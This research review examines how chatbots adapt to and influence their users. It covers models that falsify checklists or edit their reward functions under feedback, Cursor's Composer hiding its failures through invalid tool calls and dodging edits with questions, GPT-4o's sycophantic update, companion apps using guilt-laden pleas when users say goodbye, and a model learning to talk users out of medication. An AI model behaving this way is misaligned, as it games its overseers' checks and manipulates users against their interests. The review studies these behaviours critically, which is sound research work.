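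*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as a model's scores for its own essay diverging significantly from those of people using the same criteria. The model writes an essay under one prompt and scores it under another, then revises the essay and scores it again. No user takes part, so any divergence comes from the model's response to its own judgments.

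McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, measured the extent to which feedback in the context helps models find ways to cheat. A model attempted a task and saw its score. If the score was low, the researchers told it to reflect on how to do better and try again, with all its earlier attempts still in its context. In one task, the model could succeed only by editing a checklist to mark research it hadn't done as complete.

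GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts, but with feedback, and no change to its weights, it did so in 2% of sequences. More attempts alone wouldn't explain the difference. Zero successes in 10,000 attempts suggests a rate below about 0.03%, so ten independent attempts would produce a success less than 0.3% of the time. More capable models, also with unchanged weights, found the trick sooner and more often, in up to 97% of sequences.

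These models adapted to the consequences of their outputs, but much of that result came from the experiment's design. Only cheating could earn a high score, and a low score came with a request to do better, so an obedient model had good reason to try something else. Some of the apparent cheating was also a well-meant attempt to finish the remaining research when, according to the instructions, it was too late. The experiment shows that models can use feedback to find a strategy they would rarely try unprompted, but not that they look for ways to improve a user's reaction when nobody asks them to.

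Tactics that a model finds in context can still end up in its weights. McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its successful attempts across a series of tasks. In two of three runs, the resulting model occasionally edited its reward function on a new task, in a single attempt without feedback. Training on successes from ordinary single attempts never produced this behavior. The numbers were very small, but the result suggests how a tactic discovered in one conversation could recur in later ones.

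### Persuading when told to

In an ordinary chat, the only feedback a model gets is the user's next message. To adapt, the model has to infer from that message whether its approach is working. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models do this when their task is to persuade.

Another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, played clients with detailed personalities that the persuader couldn't see. The persuader had to change the client's opinion in a debate, help them towards a more positive outlook in counselling, or get them to agree to an everyday request. After three exchanges, DeepSeek-v3.2 also rated the persuader's effect on a nine-point scale. GPT-5.1 had the highest average score, 5.79, and Qwen3-8B the lowest, 4.05. Nearly all the models wrote good arguments, so the differences came mostly from whether the arguments suited the client.

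Five of the models also debated for six exchanges. The stronger ones kept gaining influence, while the weaker ones levelled off and the smaller ones sometimes repeated themselves. Scores for tailoring the argument to the client stopped rising earlier than scores for changing the client's mind, so the later gains seem to come more from continuing to build the case than from understanding the client better.

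When the persuaders could read the client's profile, their effect scores rose by 18.24% on average, whereas an inaccurate profile made little difference. This suggests that knowing too little about the user limits how well models can persuade, which fits the earlier evidence that they predict individual users rather badly. Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to infer the profile from the conversation, which also made the persuaders more effective.

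These scores are only a rough guide to persuading people. In real Reddit debates, DeepSeek's effect scores separated successful from unsuccessful persuasion with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. But this fell to 0.67 when the simulated client had to write the person's final message, so the client's simulated view often changed when the real person's hadn't, or stayed the same when the real person's had changed. In a small study, the same persuader averaged 4.94 with five people and 4.77 with simulated versions of them, though the scores for individual conversations were only moderately correlated.

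*Ψ-Bench* measures models' ability to persuade, whereas Williams and colleagues' experiments measure their tendency to do so without being told. Han and colleagues' models changed their arguments in response to what clients wrote. One switched from abstract principles to practical effects when a client complained that protests block traffic. These models might well pass a version of the counterfactual test in which the client responds to a different kind of argument. But they were instructed to persuade, and the same model might not try to when someone asks it for a recipe. Llama-3-8B learned from the ratings to talk users into skipping medication, without being instructed to, but it had only two replies in which to do so.

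An experiment could combine the two by training a capable model on user ratings over long conversations, with no instruction to persuade. After training, partway through a conversation, the researchers would change what makes some users respond warmly, without telling the model. If the trained model switched tactics to regain the warm replies more often than an untrained copy did, it would have learned to steer users, not just to repeat phrases that used to please them.

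## Is the loop from deployment back to training being closed?

The experiments on steering used ratings from simulated users, but companies also train chatbots on real users' reactions. In 2023, Kulveit and colleagues predicted that developers would let models learn from their own effects on the world, through routes ranging from published text to continuous learning. All of these routes now exist in some form. How quickly reactions reach the weights matters, but a model can learn to influence people only through the effects that training credits to its replies, and most of these systems credit a reply only with its early effects.

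### Model-written text in later training data

The slowest route begins when people publish a chatbot's text, which developers later collect for pre-training. Researchers looking at this route mostly study whether model-written text makes later models worse. One worry, known as model collapse, is that successive generations of models trained on earlier models' output gradually stop producing the rarer kinds of human writing.

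Training on conversations from deployment can make a model worse if the replies in them are poor. In a small check in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to imitate replies that older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, had written in real chats. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 81.9% to 73.2%, its score on a knowledge test fell from 58.1% to 51.2%, and its other scores fell too. Many of the replies were probably worse than what Qwen would have written, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

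Imitation of this kind makes a reply more likely whether the user loved it or gave up on it, so the model doesn't learn from it which replies have which effects. People can still favour some text by reposting it, but that selection takes months or years and acts on published writing in general.

### Turning a follow-up into a training signal

Stored conversations are more informative because they include the user's reaction. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. They found that 1.25% were praise and 26.5% were new attempts at an earlier request, with feedback about what was wrong. After the fifth turn, the share of these new attempts rose to 83%.

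Their method uses these complaints to train the model. If a user asks for more detail, for example, the model rewrites its earlier reply to address the request, and training makes the rewrite more likely relative to the original. In a small study, ten people preferred the trained model's replies to those of the original Llama-3.1-8B 72.6% of the time. The raw feedback was too noisy to use without filtering. When the researchers stopped removing poor requests and rewrites, the gain on their main test shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5.

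The users in this data were talking to ChatGPT, but the model trained on their conversations was Llama. The researchers replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones that Llama wrote. Because the users never saw these replies, training could not account for how they might have changed what users wrote next. Jin and colleagues expect "major gains" from an online version, in which a deployed model keeps learning from its own conversations.

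Kleine Buening and colleagues do without the rewrite. Let x be the conversation so far, y the reply and o the user's next message. For each token yᵢ of the reply, they compute

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens of y) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens of y)

For each token, A is the model's log-probability for the token when the prompt also contains the user's next message, minus its log-probability without that message. Training makes a token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The model gives the extra words a lower probability when the prompt includes the complaint, so training discourages them. When the next message was about something else, A stayed close to zero.

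The researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way on about 50,000 logged exchanges, in which the replies again came from other models, and its scores rose modestly on all five tests. They also tried the method live on simulated users, with the smaller Qwen3-4B. After 250 exchanges, they reversed one user's taste, for instance from concise and casual to detailed and professional, and the model soon reversed its style. The model and its training together therefore pass a version of the counterfactual test. But the model learned to suit the user, which doesn't require changing anything about them.

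The same formula could reward changing what the user wants. Suppose someone asks where to spend a weekend, and the model answers "Rome", which it had given a 10% chance. The user then asks about hotels in Rome. Given that message, the model might give "Rome" a 60% chance, so A = log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 and training makes the suggestion more likely next time. But the user asked about Rome because the model had suggested it. Training can therefore reinforce suggestions that people readily take up, whether or not they suit them. This follows from the formula, but the experiments measured style and benchmark scores, so they don't show how large the effect would be.

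### Rewarding engagement

Companies that run social chatbots have trained on their own users for longer. Chai's 2023 system used predicted reactions only to choose among candidate replies, but its month-long trial suggests that the choice of reaction matters, because the replies most likely to get another message were not the best at bringing users back. When Irvine and colleagues chose replies that users were likely to answer, conversations became 23.6% longer and 12.1% more users were still active after 30 days. When they chose replies that users were unlikely to regenerate, conversations grew only 3.6% longer, but retention rose by 24.7%.

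Meta has used signals from users to train a deployed model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Classifiers also predicted whether a real user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, and these predictions helped select replies for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning then improved single replies to fixed conversation histories, so a reply got no credit for what happened in later turns.

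Meta also tested each release over a longer period, randomly assigning users to the old or the new version and comparing their engagement over a week. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement, by as much as 19.4% on a measure of how much active users engaged. Because users stayed with one version for the week, a version could do better in these trials by changing its users, as in the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested. But eight comparisons select far more weakly than thousands of gradient steps, so a habit of changing users would mostly have to arise by luck.

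Meta also found a commercial reason to train on more recent conversations. Reinforcement learning on conversations with the latest version of its model produced 10.6% more engagement among active users than the same training on conversations with older versions. But optimizing too hard for the reward reduced engagement. Version 12 beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but active users engaged with it 2.9% less.

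Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's general assistant on the heart emojis that users attach to about one reply in a thousand. They trained a reward model to predict the hearts and added its score to the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety, with three different weights.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
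|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart as they end a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one in the training data. The trained models therefore tended to end conversations, and the one with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who weren't leaving.

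These models lost no reward by saying goodbye, because the reward for a reply did not include hearts on later replies. If it had, ending the chat early would have meant losing chances to earn them. Whether a model learns to prolong conversations or cut them short can therefore depend on how much of the later conversation counts toward each reply's reward.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of training on user reactions is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about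 24 hours.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and the post-mortem doesn't separate the contribution of each change.

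User reactions influenced the release as well as the training. In a small trial before launch, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it relied on the users' reactions and released the model.

A thumbs up on a single reply rewards pleasing the user now, much as in the one-reply therapy experiments, and gives no credit for shaping what the user later wants. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible remedy for flattery that people come to regret, but it may create a new problem. If OpenAI credits replies with users' satisfaction weeks later, training could reward a model for changing what satisfies them.

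### A new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent called Composer, runs the fastest published loop with real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the result and releases it. Because the cycle is so short, the model being trained is nearly the same as the one people reacted to.

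In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Response times also fell by 10.3%, which may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward during training. One involved tool calls, the fixed-format commands it writes to act on a user's files. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, and the model began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Training made ordinary failures less likely but didn't discourage invalid calls, so these could make up a growing share of failures without being rewarded directly. In effect, the invalid calls kept the model's failures out of its training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

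The second case matters more for conversational roles. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. Asking then scores better than editing whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of being kept. Cursor does want Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but because of a quirk in the actual reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing fell steeply. Staff noticed and changed the reward.

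Of the cases with real users, this one comes closest to a model learning to change its own role. Composer edited less and asked users more questions, and the next message it received was more often an answer than a judgment of its code. The habit also depended on how users reacted. If they had always kept its edits, Composer would have had no incentive to avoid making them.

It is less clear that the users' answers mattered. The model may have learned to ask questions that made its next edit safer, which is ordinary clarification of the kind CollabLLM learned. Or it may have asked only to avoid a penalty, which would work equally well if the user never replied. Cursor's explanation, that the model escaped punishment for code it didn't write, suggests the second. The test suggested for CollabLLM, retraining with simulated users who ignore questions, would help here too. If the model still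 learned to ask, it would be asking to avoid the penalty rather than to get information from the user.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation because they are trying to get something done, so each exploit soon shows up as a problem to fix. This is plausible for code, which either works or doesn't, but much less reassuring for advice or companionship. There, the model may be changing the judgement users need to notice an exploit, and GPT-4o's early users liked the sycophantic version.

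*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to OpenClaw, the personal agent that keeps its own memory files. The system updates the model after every 16 replies while people continue to use it. A judge model reads the user's next message and rates the previous reply as good, bad or neutral. If the message contains a correction, the judge also turns it into a short hint, and training moves the model towards what it would have written with the hint.

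They tested this only on simulated people: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a preference that the first message of a session didn't mention. A model shared by all three learned their preferences after about ten sessions each, and separate models took about 15. The student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, and the model learned to provide it. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can't by itself tell benign from harmful feedback, and this example suggests why that matters. If the result holds for real people, one person could change an agent's weights enough to noticeably alter its character within a couple of weeks of daily use.

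### How far ahead the reward looks

Updating a model more often doesn't make its training account for longer-term effects of its replies. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. OpenClaw-RL treats a user's message as feedback only on the reply just before it, and Zhao and colleagues likewise don't credit earlier turns for later reactions.

Suppose Composer gradually taught programmers to write clearer requests. Later versions would receive easier requests and score better, but training would not credit the earlier replies that taught the programmers. *Performative Prediction* describes this kind of repeated retraining, in which a model changes its data without being trained to do so. Training could still reinforce the teaching indirectly, as in the Q-learning experiment, because consecutive versions behave alike and share users. Comparing two replies to the same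 message would remedy this, but it is rarely possible because a live user normally sees only one.

These cases are fairly good evidence that training on real users can teach a model habits that depend on the user's next reaction, such as closing a chat or asking a question instead of making an edit. They are weak evidence that a model learns to build up a role over many turns, because hardly any of this training would have rewarded that.

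Training does assign credit over longer spans in some settings without a live user. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. When a session outgrows the context, the model writes a summary and continues from it, and training credits the final reward to every token the model wrote, including the summaries. Like a note in a memory file, a summary helps only by changing what the model reads next. A model that learns to write good summaries is therefore learning to influence what it reads later, though that is its own notes and not a person's reply.

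Developers thus reward models for long-term effects in simulated conversations but only for short-term effects with real people, and several have reasons to combine the two. Cursor expects its agents to work for hours between messages, so each user reaction will cover more of what the model did. Han and colleagues list retention and trust among the signals they might train on next, but warn that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from a single reply. That difficulty may delay this kind of training more than caution about its effects.

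## What do controlled studies show about users over days and weeks?

Training on real users rarely rewards a reply for anything that happens more than a few hours later. Even without being trained to, a chatbot may still change its users over days or weeks, and therefore change what they write to it. To measure such changes, researchers randomly assign people to chatbots that behave differently and question the participants repeatedly.

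Controlled studies often measure users' loneliness, attachment to the chatbot, and willingness to take its advice. These affect the model's later inputs only if they change what users write. The studies also measure the writing itself, such as how much users disclose or whether they send another message. These measures are direct evidence of an effect on later inputs.

### Five conversations, with and without memory

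In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had people talk with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's model started afresh every day. Another group's model was given a summary of the person's earlier conversations, and a third group's model was given a description of the person that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from answers to a long questionnaire. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the analysis covers 992 of them.

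People felt closer to the model as the days passed and reported deeper, more intimate conversations. Both changes were small. Closeness rose by d = 0.19 per session and reported intimacy by d = 0.12. Cohen's d is an effect divided by a standard deviation, and 0.2 conventionally counts as small. Neither kind of personalisation detectably changed these trends.

Closeness and intimacy rose in every group, so we can't use random assignment to explain the rise. The study had no comparison group that went without AI or wrote a diary instead. The researchers also assigned each day's topic, which the model stated at the start of the conversation. In the order the paper lists them, the topics move from what makes a relationship healthy to a past hurt and then to a difficult conversation the person still needs to have. If people discussed them in that order, they would probably have reported more intimacy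 by the end whatever the model was like.

Akbulut and colleagues also counted disclosures in people's messages. They used Gemini to split the messages into single statements and pick out feelings, opinions, personal experiences and facts about the writer. The count rose by 0.16 per session in the group without personalisation and by 0.25 in the memory group, for total rises of 0.62 and 1.01 from the first session to the last. The extra rise with memory was tiny (d = 0.08, p = 0.011) and came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The count averaged 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without over all five sessions, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.052).

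If the effect is real, it may arise simply because memory allows follow-up questions. A user who mentions a quarrel one day may get a question the next day about how it ended, and answering means disclosing more. People in the memory group did not report disclosing more than the others, so they may not have noticed the difference.

The personalised models had longer instructions about tailoring their replies, so memory was not the only difference between the groups. These instructions seem to have had their own effect, because after the first session, when the memory model had nothing to remember yet, people were already less inclined to follow its advice than the unpersonalised model's (d = −0.35). But the instructions stayed the same all week, so they explain a constant difference between groups more easily than a growing one.

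The week may also have affected how comfortable people felt asking others for advice. Akbulut and colleagues report that people in the memory and unpersonalised groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts. People in the questionnaire group ended the week 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts than the unpersonalised group, after adjusting for comfort at the start. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a model with a file of facts about someone seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person, than one that remembers earlier chats.

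### What random assignment identifies

Write Y(A) for a person's outcome after a month with chatbot A, and Y(B) for the same person's outcome after a month with chatbot B. Nobody can observe both. But if a coin toss decides who gets which chatbot, the two groups are alike on average beforehand, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates

E[Y(A) − Y(B)]

Randomly assigning people to different chatbots lets a study measure the combined effect of everything that differs between the chatbots, including whatever follows as each person and chatbot react to one another. It doesn't show which reply or feature was responsible. Random assignment also doesn't justify comparing groups that people have sorted themselves into, such as heavy and light users.

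The two kinds of comparison are easy to confuse in a four-week trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

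Over the month, people became very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. Again, no group went without AI, so the time of year could explain both changes. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than others who had started at the same level. But they chose how long to chat, and loneliness may have led them to chat for longer.

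Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, voice users were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.07 to 0.11 points less dependent on a scale from 1 to 5. These differences are small, and they are hard to interpret because the assigned mode also changed how long people chatted. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice.

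Suppose voice has no effect on loneliness, but people chat for longer when they are having a bad month. Six minutes a day is a lot for a text user but typical for someone with the engaging voice. Comparing people who chatted for six minutes would then match text users in a bad month with voice users in an average one, and voice would appear to protect against loneliness. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't help, since the bad month came later. The same problem affects the finding that personal topics made people slightly lonelier but less dependent. The effect on time spent talking is more secure because it doesn't require comparing people who chatted for the same amount of time.

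### Attachment without better health

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how much a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. They steered Llama-3.1-70B along a trained direction, with λ setting the strength. The model was formal and distant at λ = −1, while at λ = 1 it was warm, talked about itself and showed an interest in the relationship. They assigned each person one of five values of λ, and 1,996 British adults had at least one conversation. Participants were meant to talk with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional matters or government policy.

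The table shows how much higher people scored with a relationship-seeking model (positive λ) than with a relationship-avoiding one (negative λ).

| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Difference |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Feeling connected to it and understood by it | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
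| Relying on it | 2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |

Most of these effects peaked at a moderate dose, around λ = 0.5. The median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, as rated by GPT-4.1. Yet after four weeks, relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). The confidence intervals were narrow, so a large average benefit or harm over this period is unlikely, though some people may still have gained or suffered.

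Kirk and colleagues think people came to want relationship-seeking models more while liking them less, as can happen in addiction. In the first session, people rated these models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of the week grew over the same period. Liking fell while sadness rose in 23% of people, and the researchers estimate that relationship-seeking models produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people exposed to them.

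The comparison with addiction seems premature. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and being sad to lose something is different from craving it more each week. The researchers also sorted people by whether each trend went up or down, so someone whose ratings barely changed could still be placed in the worrying category.

Sycophancy may affect people's other relationships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. One group used no AI, and the others used a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. People assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. The researchers picked dilemmas in which the person had done or was considering something that might be unwise,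 such as ending a friendship, so that agreement could do harm.

By the end of the trial, people who used the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral AI group (d = 0.19). People in the sycophantic AI group were also less satisfied with their social interactions, rating them 5.51 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), although they spent no less time with other people. The trial found no significant effect on how well people felt others understood them, on their intellectual humility, or on whether they thought they were better than average.

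The group without AI filled in only the first and last surveys, and the effects on advice and satisfaction are comparisons with the neutral AI. These comparisons measure the effect of a chatbot's agreement with users, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic AI lowered people's satisfaction with others by making them feel almost as well understood by the AI as by their friends. Statistically, the smaller difference between how well understood they felt by each accounts for 41% of the effect. But the study didn't randomize this difference, so other events could have affected both it and satisfaction. For example, someone who fell out with a friend during the study might well have felt less understood by people and less satisfied with them, regardless of the chatbot.

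A single conversation can have larger effects than these. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, also described in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers instructed the model to treat some people's behaviour as justified and other people's as unjustified. People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

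This compares approval with disapproval, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference. A further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that disapproval may have contributed a good deal. In it, 1,099 people talked to either a sycophantic or a neutral AI about a conflict. One conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. But the experiments measured somewhat different things, and people can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more.

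### What people wrote next

Users' feelings of attachment are only indirect evidence of what they later say to the model. Fang and colleagues analysed the conversations and found that text users disclosed more about themselves than voice users did. ChatGPT's text messages contained about as much self-disclosure as the users' did. However, text users may have disclosed more simply because people prefer to type private things, especially when others could overhear them.

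Comparing the two voices is cleaner because everyone was speaking and the main difference was in ChatGPT's instructions. Conversations with the engaging voice had more small talk and less discussion of facts, while people using the neutral voice more often sought advice and explanations. People also disclosed more overall to the engaging voice, though they didn't talk more about feelings. So a model's manner can change the subject of a conversation as well as its mood. This analysis was exploratory. GPT-4o summarised each conversation and GPT-4o-mini assigned the summary to one of 15 topics, so some of the extra small talk may have come from the chatbot.

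To look for signs of attachment, Kirk and colleagues told people at the end of the study that the servers would shut down, then let them either write the AI one goodbye message or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time and earned nothing, but 44% still did it. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had used the AI only once, though those people were in a separate study, so the comparison isn't randomised.

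Overall, warm models did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones. Moderately relationship-seeking models got the most, but the coldest model also got a good many. People said they were sadder to lose a warm model, but this did not reliably make them more likely to write to it again. Reported attachment may therefore be a poor guide to what people type.

Sycophancy seems to make people want to return. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, people rated themselves 0.61 points more likely, on a seven-point scale, to use the sycophantic model again for similar questions. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

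Neither experiment measured whether people came back. But they show that a developer who chose models by asking people which one they wanted to continue with would select for sycophancy.

Agreement might also shorten a conversation. After one chat about a personal problem, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI were more likely to feel they had discussed the problem enough than people who had talked to a neutral one (d = 0.26). A flattered user might therefore end the conversation sooner but come back another day to discuss something else. If so, rewarding a model for longer conversations would train it to behave differently than rewarding it for return visits.

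### When the user says goodbye

Users who say goodbye don't plan to send another message, so farewells are a good place to look for a chatbot's influence on whether they do. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines how companion apps reply to farewells. GPT played the user in chats on apps including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, and after the chatbot's fourth reply it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each platform, and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

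The chatbot's tactics include implying that the user is hurting it by leaving, pressing the user with questions that seem to demand an answer, and carrying on as though the user had not said goodbye.

These replies came from working apps, so people on such apps may get similar ones when they try to leave. But this part of the work used a language model as the user, so it can't show how long people stay. Measuring that requires randomly giving people who say goodbye either a manipulative reply or a plain farewell, then counting the messages that follow. This isolates the effect of a single reply on the user's next input. A trial that assigns people a whole chatbot for a month can't do this, because by the second day the two groups' conversations already differ in many ways.

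Even if a chatbot's plea to stay does keep people talking, the plea could have several causes. The developer may have instructed the model to play a clingy character, the model may be imitating goodbyes in romantic fiction, or training on engagement may have favoured such pleas. A chatbot that ignores a goodbye may simply have handled an unusual message badly.

The reward can also have the opposite effect, as when training on heart emojis taught Meta's assistant to end chats. The researchers did not vary how users reacted to the pleas, so we can't tell from the 1,200 replies whether the pleas pass the counterfactual test.

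### The researchers chose the behaviour

In all of these trials, the researchers decided how the models would differ. Ibrahim and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues wrote instructions for the models, while Kirk and colleagues changed the models' activations. The trials can therefore show that a warm or flattering model changes people, but they give no evidence that a model learned to be warm or flattering in order to change them.

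Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues tested whether simulated users could change the chatbot's manner halfway through a conversation, for example by telling a friendly one to act more like a tool. With strong steering, the chatbot's relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models given their personality by a prompt. Steering was a good choice for the trial because it kept participants from changing their assigned condition through conversation.

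The model received the same push towards warmth whether or not the user enjoyed it, so the added warmth was not a strategy, and the push would fail the counterfactual test within a conversation. Users still changed, so a fixed habit is enough to produce attachment. Attachment in users is therefore not evidence that a model is pursuing it.

In an ordinary chat, an affectionate user can make the model more affectionate, which may in turn affect the user. The steering also weakened this loop, so Kirk and colleagues' trial measured how a nearly fixed manner affects people. It may understate how much more affectionate an ordinary chatbot and its user can become together, or overstate it if most users would have asked a warm model to tone it down.

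The trials show how the choice of measure affects developers' incentive to make models relationship-seeking. In ratings collected after a first conversation, relationship-seeking has an 11-point advantage in how engaging people find the model. In ratings from the twentieth conversation, the advantage is 4 points. But switching to a longer-term measure would not necessarily remove the incentive, because moderate relationship-seeking would still score highest on people's intention to seek AI companionship in future.

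### Dropout, observation and simulated users

In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) review the methods for studying people and chatbots over time. They argue that controlled trials are best at isolating causes, but that participants drop out, that they may behave differently when they know researchers are watching, and that most trials last only weeks.

Random assignment balances the groups at the start of a trial, but dropout can unbalance them. Akbulut and colleagues analysed only people who completed all five sessions. If people who disliked being remembered had left the memory group, those who stayed would have been more willing to disclose, and that alone would have raised the count. Dropout rates were similar across the groups, which is reassuring, but people could still have left each group for different reasons.

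In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, 84.3% of people assigned to a chatbot completed all 12 sessions. The analysis included those who dropped out, using a method that assumes their missing answers depend only on things the researchers had measured. That assumption would fail if, for example, people left because the chatbot had just upset them.

People who know that researchers will read their conversations may share fewer secrets, or more because the study seems to be about secrets. This alone would not create a difference between groups, but it could make a real difference larger or smaller than it would be in private use.

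Payment and scheduling are a more serious limitation than any of these for studying what people write next. Akbulut and colleagues paid a bonus for completing all five sessions, Kirk and colleagues scheduled a conversation for every weekday, and Ibrahim and colleagues required between 7 and 20 turns in each session. These rules keep people in the study, but they also largely determine whether a person writes again and for how long, which are the reactions that engagement training rewards. Fang and colleagues set only a minimum time, which is one reason their trial could detect that people talked longer to a voice. The live comparisons run by Chai and Meta are better evidence on this point because users came and went as they pleased, but those companies measured engagement and not wellbeing.

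Simulated users never drop out, and testing on them puts no one at risk. Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulations become less realistic over long periods, because the number of ways a person's life could develop grows. Simulations can also reproduce stereotypes, and they are unlikely to reveal a risk that is absent from the simulator's training data. In the experiments with role vectors, a model playing the user drifted back towards its assistant persona after tens of messages. That is a problem for studying conversational roles, because a change in the simulated user could come from the simulator and not from the chatbot under test.

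Field studies of ordinary chats are more natural than either, but without random assignment it's hard to separate a chatbot's effects on people from the effects of everything else that happened to them.

Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to turn long-term measures of users into training rewards. For example, a model would lose reward if its users showed signs of losing a skill. This might make chatbots better for people, but it would also reward models for changing their users over weeks, which current training hardly ever does. If the measure came from users' own messages, as they propose, a model could score well either by helping people stay capable or by getting them to write as if they were capable.

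## What do usage records show about what people write next?

Usage records can cover years of conversations that people started for their own reasons. Without random assignment, though, what people write may change only because different people are writing.

### When the users change but their habits don't

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users in January, and each has one conversation a month. Brief users send two messages per conversation and talkative users send six. By June another 100 people have joined, and more of them are talkative than in the January group.

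| Group | Brief users | Talkative users | Average messages per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January users | 80 | 20 | 2.8 |
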